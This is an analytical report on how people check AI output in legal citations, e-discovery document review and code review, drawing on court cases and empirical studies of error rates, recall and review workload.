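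In both English cases, other people had to do the skipped check. Haringey's solicitor searched for the five cases, then instructed a barrister to help. In *Al-Haroun*, a judicial assistant went through all 45 citations. Establishing that a case does not exist is also harder than confirming that one does, because the searcher has to rule out a misspelled name or a wrong number. A lawyer who skips a check that takes a few minutes can therefore create several hours of work for the other side.

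### Two rulings that judges withdrew

No opposing side checks a judge's ruling before it is issued, and other lawyers may rely on it afterward. On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion that allowed a shareholders' lawsuit against the company CorMedix to continue. The opinion attributed sentences to two real decisions that do not contain them, and it placed a New Jersey case in New York. It apparently contained no invented cases, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025). ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that a lawyer for CorMedix listed the errors, including misstated outcomes of cases, in a letter on 22 July, and the judge withdrew the opinion the next day. Above the Law also reports that shareholders suing another company had by then cited the opinion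 as persuasive precedent.

In a letter to the body that administers the federal courts, Neals (2025) explains that a law school intern used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but an early draft went onto the court's public record by mistake before this review.

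Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July and replaced it three days later. Wingate (2025) says that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with a first draft, and that the draft did not go through the usual review. According to MeriTalk, the order's errors included naming parties who weren't in the case, misquoting a statute, and referring to declarations by four people with no connection to the case. Even a flawless citation check would have missed most of these errors, because finding them requires comparing the order with the case file.

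The two letters, dated a day apart, describe the failure in almost identical sentences, and no one outside the chambers has published a check of their account. If it is right, both chambers had a sound checking procedure but could publish a ruling without completing it. The failure in *Lacey* was different because no particular person was responsible for checking. Giving clerks more time would not have fixed the chambers' problem, but blocking publication of any draft without a completed checklist might have.

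### Why a count of cases gives no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held just over 500 cases in November 2025 and has grown since. These cases show that the problem is common and international, but they can't show how often a filing made with AI contains a fake citation.

Calculating the rate of faulty filings requires the total number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows because lawyers rarely say when they have used AI. It also requires the number of faulty filings, but the database can include only those that somebody noticed and a court then wrote about. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,000 known cases. If they came from a million AI-assisted filings and courts caught one faulty filing in ten, 1 per cent of filings would be faulty. If the same 1,000 cases came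 from ten million filings and courts caught half of the faulty ones, the rate would be 0.02 per cent, one-fiftieth as high.

Growth in the count is ambiguous for the same reason, since more lawyers may be making the mistake or opponents may have learned to look for it. The detected errors are also unrepresentative, because an invented case is easy to prove and embarrassing to defend, while citing a real case that doesn't quite support the argument looks like ordinary advocacy. Many of the known offenders, including several of Sharp's examples, are people without lawyers, so their filings are weak evidence about the legal profession.

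Researchers could estimate the rate of citation errors by drawing filings at random and checking every citation in them. They would need to do the same with filings from before 2022, since lawyers misquoted cases long before they used chatbots.

### Which responses add checking

Courts have responded most visibly with sanctions. Wilner struck out Lacey's briefs, refused her the documents she had sought in them, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. In *Ayinde*, the barrister and the law centre each had to pay the council £2,000. The High Court also referred the barrister, and the solicitors in *Ayinde* and the case heard with it, to their regulators. It warned that a public reprimand would rarely be enough in future.

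Sanctions increase checking only if they change what other lawyers do before filing. The sums in these cases were modest. At $400 an hour, the full 6.5-hour check would cost $2,600, so a lawyer considering only a penalty like the one in *Lacey* would find the check worthwhile if skipping it carried more than about an 8 per cent risk of that penalty. The £2,000 orders were for about as much as the check would cost. Referral to a regulator probably deters more because it threatens a lawyer's career. The heaviest penalties are for contempt of court, which can bring up to two years in prison in England, but only if the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so even serious carelessness does not qualify.

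Sanctions can also miss the people responsible. Wilner imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, but acknowledged that Lacey would suffer from losing the motion despite not being at fault. The High Court's most promising step was to say it would ask in future cases whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical measures to prevent misuse. They can give a junior time to check citations, or assign somebody else to do it.

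Under Rule 11, anyone who presents a document to an American federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, also required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Such a form might have helped in *Lacey*, because the partner whose signature was on the brief was the one who had used AI. If the K&L Gates associate had signed instead, he would have certified in good faith that it contained no AI-generated material. His firm blocked access to such tools for lawyers without special training, and he had received the material by email from another firm.

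A certificate would be more useful if it named the person who opened each case and the database where they found it, whether or not anyone used AI. Wilner's order for a personal review came close to this. The review uncovered eight problems beyond the two he had raised, but he ordered it only after the errors had reached him.

Professional guidance has the weakest record. English regulators and professional bodies began warning about invented citations in 2023, and the High Court concluded that guidance on its own was "insufficient". The Ellis George partner had read the California bar's guidance and knew he was supposed to check his sources. Neals had told his staff not to use generative AI, but the intern used it anyway. He has since put the ban in writing. Some judges and law professors criticised that step in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in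 Courts* (2025), arguing that courts have more to gain by embracing the technology. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 offers only general suggestions, such as considering whether to disclose the use of AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, has called for formal rules.

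Some guidance also recommends weak checks. An English tax tribunal suggested telling the AI not to answer if it was unsure and asking it about the weaknesses of the case. The High Court disagreed that these steps would reduce the risk much, and said that the critical safeguard was to compare the output with an authoritative source. Asking a model about its own citations is not an independent check, and doing so failed to expose the fake cases in *Mata*.

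Automated citation checkers help only if somebody runs them. Both American judges already had such software, but nobody ran the faulty drafts through it. A court could avoid that problem by running a checker on every document as it arrives, which would probably have flagged the two invented cases in *Lacey* and most of the bad quotations within minutes. A checker would be less help when a cited case is real but doesn't support the argument. Lawyers might also skip reading the cases after a clean report, or skip their own check because the court was going to run one.

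Wingate's new procedure is more demanding. A second clerk must independently review every draft before the judge sees it, and staff must print all the cited cases and attach them to the final draft. The printouts don't prove that anyone has read the cases, but staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, and a judge can quickly see whether the printouts are attached. Of all these measures, Wingate's procedure most clearly adds work before sign-off, and it takes a clerk's time on every ruling, including the great majority that contain no errors.

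### Ordinary negligence, or a predictable result of workload?

Many judges think the only new thing about unchecked AI citations is the tool. Sharp compares relying on AI research to relying on the work of a trainee, for which the lawyer has always been responsible. Invented authorities also predate AI chatbots. An English barrister went to prison in the 2000s after causing another person to put one before a court. The barrister in *Ayinde* could have checked her citations on the National Archives' case law website or in her Inn's library. On this view, a lawyer who signs a filing without checking it is negligent, whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a client or a tired junior.

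The competing view is that busy people can be expected to make these errors when they receive plausible text that takes hours to check. Most of the evidence for this view comes from the lawyers' and judges' own accounts. Lacey's lawyers said they used AI to save time "during a period of constrained resources". The law centre had few staff and a very large caseload, the pupil barrister described an extremely busy practice, and Wingate mentioned his "very busy docket". In *Lacey*, the time AI saved on research seems to have gone into preparing for a trial, much as the law of stretched systems predicts.

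But people explaining a mistake to a judge or a senator have good reason to mention how busy they were, and there is no comparison group of equally busy lawyers who did check. *Lacey* also fits the workload explanation less well than it first appears. At least four lawyers worked on a ten-page brief, and the associate found time to verify his own cases under the same deadline. The team had not made a specific person responsible for the citations in the outline. A large firm can easily do that, so "ordinary negligence" seems a fair description.

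The High Court accepted that the law centre was an overstretched charity, but pointed out that legal aid had paid for both solicitors and a barrister in Ayinde's case, and that vulnerable clients need proper standards all the more. That justifies holding the solicitor responsible, but it doesn't reduce the time that checking takes. The solicitor has since told his colleagues to check every citation that a barrister gives them. If they handle two 30-citation documents a week, checking them unaided will take 13 hours, roughly a third of one person's working week. Unless the law centre can hire somebody, those hours will come out of its other cases.

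## Legal research and document review with AI

A lawyer can check every citation in a brief within a day but can't read every document in a large lawsuit. Before an American civil trial, each side has to search its own records and hand over those relevant to the other side's requests. This search, known as document review, used to leave much of a large collection unopened. Software can now examine all of it, so AI may make document review more thorough as well as faster.

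### Why people cannot read everything

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, mentions one lawsuit in which the defendants gathered the equivalent of 80 million pages. In another, handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. In a 2012 survey by the research institute RAND, review accounted for 73 per cent of litigants' spending on producing electronic documents.

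Reading is also slow. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study in which 24 reviewers spent a total of 1,123 hours on a collection of 45,004 documents, so each read at most about 40 an hour on average. At that pace, the same team would need six months of full-time work to read a million documents.

Lawyers searched by keyword and read what came up. In 1985 the researchers David Blair and M. E. Maron tested how well this worked for experienced lawyers who knew their documents. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but they were finding about 20 per cent.

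### How software sorts the collection

The older machine-learning tools learn from reviewers, who label some documents as relevant or irrelevant. The program works out which patterns of language go with each label and scores the remaining documents. In one version, training stops once the program's predictions match the labels on a separate test set, and people read only the documents that score above a cut-off. In the other, called continuous learning, the program updates its scores as people work and keeps giving them the documents most likely to be relevant. The reviewers stop when relevant documents become rare.

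To review documents with a language model, a lawyer writes a description of what counts as relevant, and the model labels each document. The lawyer compares the model's labels with human labels on a test set and rewrites the description until the two agree well enough. Robert Keeling, a lawyer who has run several tests of these tools, says in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* that such a system reviews about two documents a second. At that rate, a million documents would take about six days.

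Both kinds of software process nearly all the documents, but people still read only a fraction of them, so they need a way to find out what the software missed.

### Estimating what the search missed

The usual method is an *elusion test*, in which lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. Software selects 150,000, which reviewers read, judging 45,000 relevant. The lawyers then draw 1,500 documents at random from the other 850,000 and find nine relevant ones.

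- Elusion rate: 9 ÷ 1,500 = 0.6 per cent
- Estimated relevant documents missed: 0.006 × 850,000 = 5,100
- *Recall*, the share of all relevant documents found: 45,000 ÷ (45,000 + 5,100) = 89.8 per cent

The estimate is rough because the sample contained only nine relevant documents. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the elusion rate is 0.27 to 1.14 per cent, which means about 2,300 to 9,700 missed documents and a recall of 82 to 95 per cent. Even if the sample had contained no relevant documents, the lawyers could not claim to have found everything. The upper limit would then be 3 divided by the sample size, as a rule of thumb, which here is 0.2 per cent, or 1,700 documents.

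A low elusion rate doesn't always mean high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a case in which lawyers find ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, almost the same result as above. But that collection of 500,000 documents holds only about 10,000 relevant ones, so the estimated 3,290 missed are about a third of them. Recall is 67 per cent, with an interval from 41 to 83 per cent.

The elusion test also can't detect relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected, because it samples only unread documents. In the first example, reviewers read and rejected 105,000 documents. If they wrongly rejected a third of the relevant documents they read, the 45,000 they kept came from 67,500 relevant ones, and true recall is 62 per cent, while the elusion test would still give 90 per cent.

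Lawyers can avoid this by also sampling the rejected documents, as recommended in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. In a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, the court-appointed special master defined the test to include rejected documents, according to the law firm Sidley.

A sample of the whole collection would show the true recall directly, but it takes more reading. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, the sample has to contain about 385 relevant documents. If one document in twenty is relevant, reviewers would have to read about 7,700 documents, which would take more than 190 hours at 40 documents an hour.

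Recall also gives equal weight to every relevant document. The 5,100 missed documents could all be routine emails, or they could include the memo that decides the case. A validation form that one federal court used in 2023 therefore covers the importance of the missed documents as well as their number.

### People, machine learning and language models compared

Two older studies challenged the assumption that human review is the benchmark for accuracy. In 2010 Herbert Roitblat and colleagues had two new teams repeat part of a review done for the US Department of Justice. Of the documents that either the original reviewers or a new team marked relevant, both marked only about 16 per cent. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack analysed searches of 569,034 emails and found that human assessors had missed between 20 and 75 per cent of the relevant ones. The searches that combined people with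 software ranged from 87 per cent recall (the share of relevant emails found) and 67 per cent precision (the share of selected emails that were relevant) to 69 per cent recall and 88 per cent precision.

Much of the favourable evidence on language models comes from companies that sell them. *Beyond the Bar* (Omrani et al., 2024), a study by the software company Relativity, tested GPT-4 in a live case. Ahmadia and four colleagues report that it reached 96 per cent recall, compared with about 55 per cent for human reviewers. Three of the five also work for Relativity. In a 2025 press release on Business Wire, the vendor Syllo claimed an average recall of 97.8 per cent and precision of 79.7 per cent over ten reviews.

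In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested Relativity's language-model tool on 1,600 documents from a real case, working with the client and an e-discovery vendor. The tool's recall was 89 per cent and its precision 85 per cent, measured against human reviewers' labels. These figures show how closely the tool agreed with the reviewers, but not whether it was more accurate than they were.

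The most informative recent comparison is the study Cameron describes, which Keeling and others at the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. The 24 reviewers used Relativity's machine-learning tool, and one lawyer used its language model on the same opioid company documents. An expert separately read a random 1,000 of the documents and judged 73 relevant. The language model had found 88 per cent of those and the human team 64 per cent, a gap of 17 documents. The lawyer spent 18 hours on the review, and the team spent 1,123. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises this as a "98% Reduction in Review Hours".

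Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and think the headline result compares two different tasks. The 64 per cent figure covers only documents that the machine-learning tool selected and a person then approved, while the 88 per cent figure covers everything the language model selected, without human approval. The result changes when both tools are treated the same way.

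| | Machine learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the collection selected | 76% | about 22% |
| Recall, counting everything selected | 97.2% | 87.7% |
| Recall, counting only what reviewers approved | 64.4% | 59.5% |

The machine-learning tool has higher recall in both rows, but it reached 97.2 per cent by sending reviewers three quarters of the documents. High recall is easy to achieve when reviewers receive that much of the collection. The language model found almost as many relevant documents in a selection less than a third as large.

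The table also shows that the human review missed 26 of the expert's 73 documents. The figures imply that reviewers had read and rejected 24 of these and that nobody had opened the other two. An elusion test can miss such errors, and according to Cameron, the team's standard check of its discarded documents reported 100 per cent recall.

Reviewers may have rejected those 24 because they understood the request differently, not because they were careless. The expert rejected 61 per cent of the documents the reviewers had marked relevant. When the researchers showed him the model's reasoning for 151 close calls, he changed his mind on ten documents he had judged irrelevant and moved six more to "borderline". The Redgrave researchers think the model caught his mistakes, while Cameron calls it automation bias. The study can't show which is right, because it had no second expert and tested only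 documents he had rejected. In either case, a reviewer who has read the model's reasoning first is not checking its work independently.

The 98 per cent saving in hours also depends on nobody reading the documents the model selects. It selected about 10,000, roughly 70 per cent of them irrelevant. Reading them all before handing them over would take about 250 hours and reduce the saving to about 76 per cent. If the firm hands them over unread, the other side has to sort them and may find confidential legal advice among them.

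Cormack and Grossman also have an interest in the result, since they devised a rival machine-learning method. When they trained one version of their method on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, it did about as well as the language model. But 2,000 decisions would take the team at least 50 hours at its pace, while the lawyer using the language model needed 18. The Redgrave study therefore supports the claim that a language model can match older methods with much less human work. It is weak evidence that the model finds more, because it covers one case, one team and one set of instructions.

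### Research and drafting

The best evidence on speed and quality in legal research comes from a randomised trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), *AI-Powered Lawyering*, first released in 2025. They gave 127 law students six tasks of the kind junior lawyers do, and randomly assigned each student to do each task without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI. The o1-preview model was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI is a legal research product that retrieves real legal sources and bases its answer on them.

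LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results from the first version of the study.

| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in time (five of six tasks) | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Gain in quality (four of six tasks) | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Invented facts or sources, all tasks | 11 | 3 |

If the students were divided evenly and finished every task, they produced about 254 pieces of work with each tool, or roughly one invention for every 23 pieces with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent. According to the 2025 abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent made about as many inventions as students working without AI. The counts are too small to rank the tools with confidence, but they suggest that using a tool that retrieves its sources does not have to increase the number of invented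 ones.

This was a clear improvement on GPT-4. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Two law firms and the two universities involved funded the newer trial, and the AI companies gave free access to their products but no money.

The higher marks came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. With o1-preview, the analysis was also deeper in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear gain came with o1-preview on a task where students analysed a single document they had been given. In most tasks, students handed the work in sooner instead of spending all the saved time looking for mistakes. Lawyers who risk losing a client might use that time to check their work.

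Magesh, Surani and colleagues examined whether commercial legal research tools hallucinate in *Hallucination-free?* (2025), first releasing their results in 2024. According to their summary, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, they put more than 200 legal questions to each system; Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's tool more than 34 per cent. GPT-4 used on its own did so 43 per cent of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

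If errors occurred independently at the 17 per cent rate, a lawyer who asked six questions for one brief would get at least one wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. But the rates depend heavily on the questions. In an earlier Stanford study, GPT-4's rate was 58 per cent. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the products tested appear to be older versions, so the figures shouldn't be used to judge what lawyers buy now.

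The newer Schwarcz trial counted made-up material in the work students handed in, after any checking they did, while Magesh and colleagues counted errors in what the software wrote. A low count in the trial could reflect a better tool, easier questions or students who caught the mistakes.

### Do lawyers use the saved time to search more widely?

None of these studies measures whether lawyers examine more material when AI speeds up the work. The trial recorded how long students took and how good their work was, but a student who read three cases could get the same mark as one who read twelve. The document review studies hold the collection fixed, so they can't show whether a firm with cheaper review would search more employees' email or go back more years. Law firms could find out from their own records by comparing how many decisions lawyers opened for each legal question, and how many people's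 files they searched in each case, before and after adopting AI.

American courts limit what a party must hand over partly by weighing the burden and cost against the likely benefit. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that cheaper review removes a common excuse for keeping a search narrow. If judges agree, firms will spend some of the time they save on wider searches, whether or not they would have chosen to.

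Wider searching might not make lawsuits cheaper or leave lawyers with more time to think, because the other side has the same tools. A podcast from Lawfare lists "arms-race dynamics in litigation" among the reasons AI may fail to lower legal costs. Each side can request more documents and make longer arguments, both of which the other side has to answer.

Better checking would take only a small part of the time saved. In the Redgrave study, where 7.3 per cent of the documents were relevant, estimating recall to within five percentage points would have required a sample of about 5,300 documents. Reading them would take about 130 hours, an eighth of the time the language model saved. Courts have so far left most decisions about checking to the parties. In litigation against Uber in 2024, a federal court ordered the company to disclose its recall but set no minimum. American judges have accepted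 machine learning for document review since 2012, but Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) notes that no authority has yet declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant.

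## Reviewing code that AI has written

Each of the two law firms in *Lacey* thought somebody else had checked the citations. Many software teams guard against this by requiring a colleague to approve a programmer's work before she can add it to the shared program. These reviews also leave a dated record, which lets researchers see what happens to checking when AI speeds up writing code.

### What a reviewer does with a pull request

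A programmer usually works on a separate copy of the code, called a *branch*. She saves related edits together as a *commit*. When the work is ready, she opens a *pull request*, a request to merge her changes into the main version. GitHub, a website many teams use for this, shows colleagues the lines she has added and removed. They can comment, ask for changes, or sign off by approving the pull request. The team later packages merged changes into a numbered *release* for users.

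A reviewer checks whether the code does what it should, including in unusual cases, and whether the tests would reveal a failure. She also looks for security holes and code that the next person won't understand. Much of what she needs to know isn't visible in the changed lines. Suppose a pull request makes a function return prices in pence instead of pounds. Every changed line may be correct and the updated tests may pass, but an invoicing program elsewhere still reads the prices as pounds. The reviewer will find the problem only if she thinks to check that program.

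Large changes are slow to review partly because their parts can affect one another. Five altered functions make 10 possible pairs, and 20 make 190. Few of those pairs matter, but the reviewer has to work out which ones do. She also has to work out why the code was written that way, and if AI wrote it, the colleague who opened the pull request may not know.

### Hochstein's argument about reminders

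Lorin Hochstein's 2025 post *Caveat promptor*, on the blog Surfing Complexity, applies the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off to reviewing AI-written code. Coding agents, which are programs that write and edit code from an instruction, produce work that always looks plausible but isn't always correct. A person therefore has to review it, and the more an agent writes, the more there is to verify. Hochstein asks how long to spend on code that already runs and passes its tests. If reviewing the code takes as long as writing it would have, there was no point in using the agent. This limits review time regardless of how long a thorough review takes.

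In Hochstein's account, developers start out sceptical and review AI-written code slowly. They gradually learn where the agent tends to go wrong and concentrate on those places. Eventually they miss a problem that contributes to an outage, and managers remind everyone that AI makes mistakes and its code must be reviewed carefully. Hochstein thinks these reminders do nothing for reliability, because developers still face the same trade-off and the same incentive to finish quickly.

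"Nothing" may be too strong, since a reminder about a particular kind of mistake at least helps reviewers know where to look. But a general appeal for care doesn't give them more time. If a reviewer with an hour and six pull requests spends 20 minutes on one, she has 8 minutes for each of the other five. Her manager can make each review more thorough by giving her more time or by sending her fewer or smaller changes.

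### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. He would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month, a count that does not reflect how well anyone reviewed the changes. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

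Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. The main estimate of its effect, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, was a factor of 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't seem to explain the increase, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

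Reviewers therefore had more and longer pull requests to read. The company also had more developers, so its total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent. Some reviews included a written comment, and others were approvals without one. Applying the published shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

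| Human review | Before, of 100 pull requests | April 2026, of 310 pull requests | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9× |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9× |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests (211, up from 89) and commented on about two-thirds more, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. As on the 48-task day in the worked example, total checking increased while each item got less. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting than before. By the end, automated reviewers were examining about 84 per cent of pull requests, up from 19 per cent.

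A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing to say. The number of comments is also hard to interpret. After the mandate, the average number of human comments per pull request rose by about 40 per cent (calculated after adding one to each average), although a smaller share of pull requests received any. Discussion may have concentrated on fewer changes, or developers may have been answering comments from the automated reviewers.

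### Longer waits, but no measure of reading time

The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and by the end of the study these made up about 90 per cent of all pull requests. He and colleagues compared them with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The figures below are for the period after the mandate.

| | AI-labelled compared with other pull requests |
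|---|---|
| First commit to opening the pull request | 3% shorter |
| Opening to first human review | 15% longer |
| First human review to merging or closing | 20% longer |
| Whole process | 22% longer |
| Human comments | 9% more |
| Rounds of review | No significant difference |
| Chance of a human review | No significant difference |

These are elapsed times, so they include nights, meetings and hours when the reviewer was doing something else. A pull request that took 20 per cent longer to get through review may have been read more closely or may have waited longer in the queue. Nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading, so the study can't directly measure how thoroughly they checked the code.

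Waiting times across the company show how it coped with the extra work. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell as the company sent a smaller share of changes through thorough human review, which was still no faster than before the surge.

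Companies in a larger study seem to have kept more of their human checking, and lost speed as a result. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After the companies introduced coding agents, pull requests rose by 23 per cent and the average time to merge one rose by 49 per cent. Comments per pull request rose by 35 per cent, and reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often. The share of employees who reviewed code grew by 14 per cent. People still did most of the reviewing, as AI wrote only 23.3 per cent of review comments.

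The rise in requested changes doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues' finding that AI-labelled pull requests needed no more rounds of review, because the two studies made different comparisons. Chen and Stratton compared companies' reviewing before and after agents arrived, while He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others that the same developer opened in the same month. If a crowded queue or a new reviewing policy affected both kinds of pull request equally, the second comparison wouldn't show the effect.

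### What a flat revert rate can establish

Errors didn't obviously increase at the company that doubled its pull requests. One sign of an error that got through review is a *revert*, a pull request that undoes an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The share that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The researchers describe this as essentially flat, but the share left unmerged rose by two-thirds, from 9 to 15 per cent.

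One reading is that code quality did not fall. Evidence for this comes from He and colleagues, who checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written work. Within seven days of merging an AI-labelled change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of code for one project) than after merging other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. These developers were busier in general, and the researchers found no significant sign that they were busier fixing bugs in particular.

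Reverts may instead be a poor measure of escaped errors. A developer reverts a change only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. AI affects that decision by making fixes quick to write. Suppose 5 per cent of changes contain a defect and developers revert 60 per cent of the defective ones. The revert rate is 3 per cent. If the defect rate doubles to 10 per cent but developers revert only 30 per cent of the defective changes and patch the rest, the revert rate is still 3 per cent.

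The company's figures fit this possibility. In the researchers' model, reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level, bug fixes to 2.6 times, and all pull requests to 1.8 times. Developers had opened about one bug fix for every two features, and the modelled growth implies that this rose to one for every 1.6. Some of the extra fixes may have been for old bugs that nobody had had time to fix, which would be an improvement. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell which bugs were new.

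AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This means developers seldom labelled a revert as AI's work, which is unsurprising because GitHub has a button that creates one. The figure doesn't measure how often they later had to revert AI-written changes.

He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality but that they can't rule out some decline. That seems right, and the evidence is consistent with a considerable increase in errors that took months to appear or that developers patched. The company could find out more by running an elusion test, as lawyers do in document review, in which experienced engineers would read a random sample of merged changes that no person had reviewed. If they read 300 and found no serious defect, the true rate of serious defects would probably be below 1 per cent, assuming the engineers can recognise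 them.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Writing code faster may also cause work to pile up before release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

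| | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Comparing the headline figures, a 180 per cent rise in commits and a 30 per cent rise in releases, slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140 per cent, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30 per cent.

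Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort the next stage needs, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how severe this is. With equal weights for code *C* and human effort *H*, final output is

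*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code from 1 to 2 raises output by 21 per cent. Increasing the code from 1 to 10 raises output by 26 per cent, and so does an unlimited amount of code. A company in this position would gain more by adding reviewers than by generating more code.

If reviewers are holding up releases, they may still be reviewing thoroughly, but the study can't confirm this. Another human stage could be causing the delay, and a release can contain ten changes or a hundred, so teams may be shipping much more code in only slightly more releases. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads. Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four.

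The increase in pull requests also varies widely between studies, from 23 per cent across the companies Chen and Stratton studied to 2.09 times per developer at the company in He's study and 2.5 times among the GitHub users in Demirer's. Much of the difference probably comes from who was measured. Chen and Stratton averaged over whole companies, including employees who may hardly have used the agents. The company in He's study had unlimited tool budgets and a public target, while Demirer's main results come from public projects.

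The length of a study also matters, because He and colleagues found that adoption produced an immediate gain of only about 12 per cent, which then grew over many months. A short study would miss most of it. They cite a trial with early-2025 tools in which AI made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower. Those developers were working on mature projects, and at the company He and colleagues studied, the gain in repositories created before 2022 was similarly small and not statistically significant. Newer AI models may also explain some of the difference, since the effects Demirer found grew with each generation of tools. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from that of longer experience but couldn't. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones.

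### Complexity and instability

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study led by He, measured the code itself instead of counting reverts. It compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that didn't. Adopters added 1.84 times as many lines of code. The researchers used static analysis, which inspects code without running it, to count warnings about possible problems and measure complexity, roughly how tangled the code is.

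Growth in the amount of code accounted for most of the change in both warnings and complexity. More code brings more warnings in total even if each line is no worse. After allowing for this growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9 per cent higher.

More complex code also slows later work. The researchers estimate that a roughly threefold increase in complexity, or a fivefold increase in warnings, would cancel the gain in speed. If the effect is proportional, the extra 9 per cent would by itself slow developers by only about 5 per cent, so most of any slowdown would have to come from the growth of the code. Reviewers would slow down too, because they have to understand the surrounding program before they can judge a change to it.

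These results look worse than the later study's flat revert rate, but both can be true, because tangled code can work correctly for years and give nobody a reason to revert it. The later study didn't measure complexity, and the Cursor study mostly covers earlier models and open-source projects, so the two studies can't show whether newer models write simpler code.

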